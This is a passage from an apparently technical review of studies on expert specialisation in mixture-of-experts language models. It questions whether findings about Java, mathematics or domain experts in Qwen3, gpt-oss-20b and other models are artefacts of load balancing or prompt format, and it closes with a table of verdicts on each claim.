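These differences are far too large to be chance, but the figures count features rather than the tokens each expert receives. A feature for a rarely used Android library counts as much as one that is active in every paragraph. With 8 of 128 experts active and an even load, Java could make up 86.7% of expert 50's tokens only if it made up at least 5.4% of all training tokens. That seems unlikely for one programming language, so expert 50 probably also processes a lot of other text. Another expert in the same layer received mostly words such as "the", "and" and "of", although many of the features it dominated concerned algorithms or exercise and health.

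That example also makes the study easier to reconcile with Lasy and colleagues' finding that experts combine many unrelated features. Some experts in Qwen3 have two themes, and the four in the table are clear cases among 128. The two studies also used different models. Lasy and colleagues asked which features in the hidden state lead the router to choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues asked which features the expert's output produces.

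Qwen3's developers balanced load over the global batch, which may have made this division of labour possible but doesn't explain why one expert should handle Java and another geometry. The finding holds as a description of one layer in one model. It would be stronger if removing expert 50 harmed Java more than removing another expert that receives as many tokens. Zhuo and colleagues suggest such a test but did not run it.

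They assigned 28 of the 128 experts to computing and 20 to mathematics and reasoning, and they suggest that these numbers reflect the subjects' shares of the training data. An even load would produce much of that match by itself, as the earlier counting argument showed. The match can't be checked because Qwen3's data mixture is not public. For comparison, they cite Llama 3's mixture, which had 17% code and 25% mathematics and reasoning. Those shares would give about 22 experts for computing and 32 for mathematics and reasoning, but they found more experts for computing.

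### The objection that routing resists reading

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick accept that experts specialise but doubt that people can make sense of the specialisation. For their best-known evidence, they took answers from 60 reasoning models to 30 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition and compared how three mixture-of-experts models routed them. Expert overlap between different reasoning models' answers to the same question was about 60%, no higher than between one reasoning model's answers to different questions.

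Every text in this experiment was a solution to a competition mathematics problem. The result shows that within this one domain, who wrote a solution affects routing about as much as which problem it solves, but it can't show that routing ignores domains. The same researchers found that web text and mathematics texts tend to use different experts, so their broader results are compatible with experts specialising by domain.

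Load balancing could explain the high overlap between every pair. If it made the load even within every text, each of the sets compared would contain 80% of the experts, and chance alone would give an overlap of about 67%. But balancing doesn't explain why the overlap is higher between one model's repeated solutions to the same question, so the routing still reflects something about the text, even if it doesn't group problems as a mathematician would.

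A second objection comes from the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, where a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon used nearly identical experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, choosing those used most on a single handwritten paragraph. On prompts about four different topics, this raised the prediction loss by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when they included the model's answers. Expert use for the exam question and the Wimbledon passage also diverged as the answer to the question grew longer.

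Load balancing is unlikely to explain the similar routing in the last layers, because it pushes a router to spread tokens over more experts. The prompt format is a better explanation. Answers from gpt-oss-20b always open with the same few tokens, and the researchers suspect that the last layers are already preparing these tokens while processing the prompt. Removing the chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns, made the routing less similar. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which lacks this kind of reasoning output, showed no comparable effect. The finding holds for chat-formatted prompts in gpt-oss-20b, but it is weak evidence about deep layers in general.

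In the third test, the model Ling-mini received pairs of prompts that differed in topic, style or language. Its expert use was nearly identical for both prompts in a pair while it read them, but diverged for some pairs as it wrote its answers. A study that records routing only on prompts may therefore miss differences that appear in the answers. Much of the published evidence comes from short benchmark questions, and the "standing committee" audit, for instance, used only the last token of each question.

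### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ST-MoE has experts for punctuation and names | survives | balancing can favour such groups but can't create them |
| ST-MoE has no language experts | undecided | a narrow window would have the same effect |
| Mixtral routes by syntax | undecided | later tests found only weak token preferences |
| Mixtral has hardly any domain experts | artefact, most likely | window and upcycling could each contribute |
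| OpenMoE routes by token and not by context | partly artefact | token preferences are real, but averages hide context and the window may hide domains |
| Routing settles early | survives in a weaker form | OLMoE also settled early, but not completely |
| Routing in gpt-oss-20b depends on context | survives | the same words used different experts, though in only two examples |
| OLMoE has domain and vocabulary experts | survives | they formed despite a balancing loss; how far vocabulary explains the domains is open |
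| Experts perform narrow tasks instead of serving domains | undecided | finer categories tend to raise the score anyway |
| Qwen3 has experts for Java, front-end code and geometry | survives | large differences between experts, but one model and no removal test |
| Qwen3 gives more experts to computing and mathematics | partly artefact | an even load ties the number of experts to the share of data |
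| Expert overlap is about 60% whether or not the question is the same | partly artefact | balancing can raise all overlaps, and every text was mathematics |
| Unrelated prompts use the same experts in deep layers | survives for gpt-oss-20b | depends largely on the prompt format |
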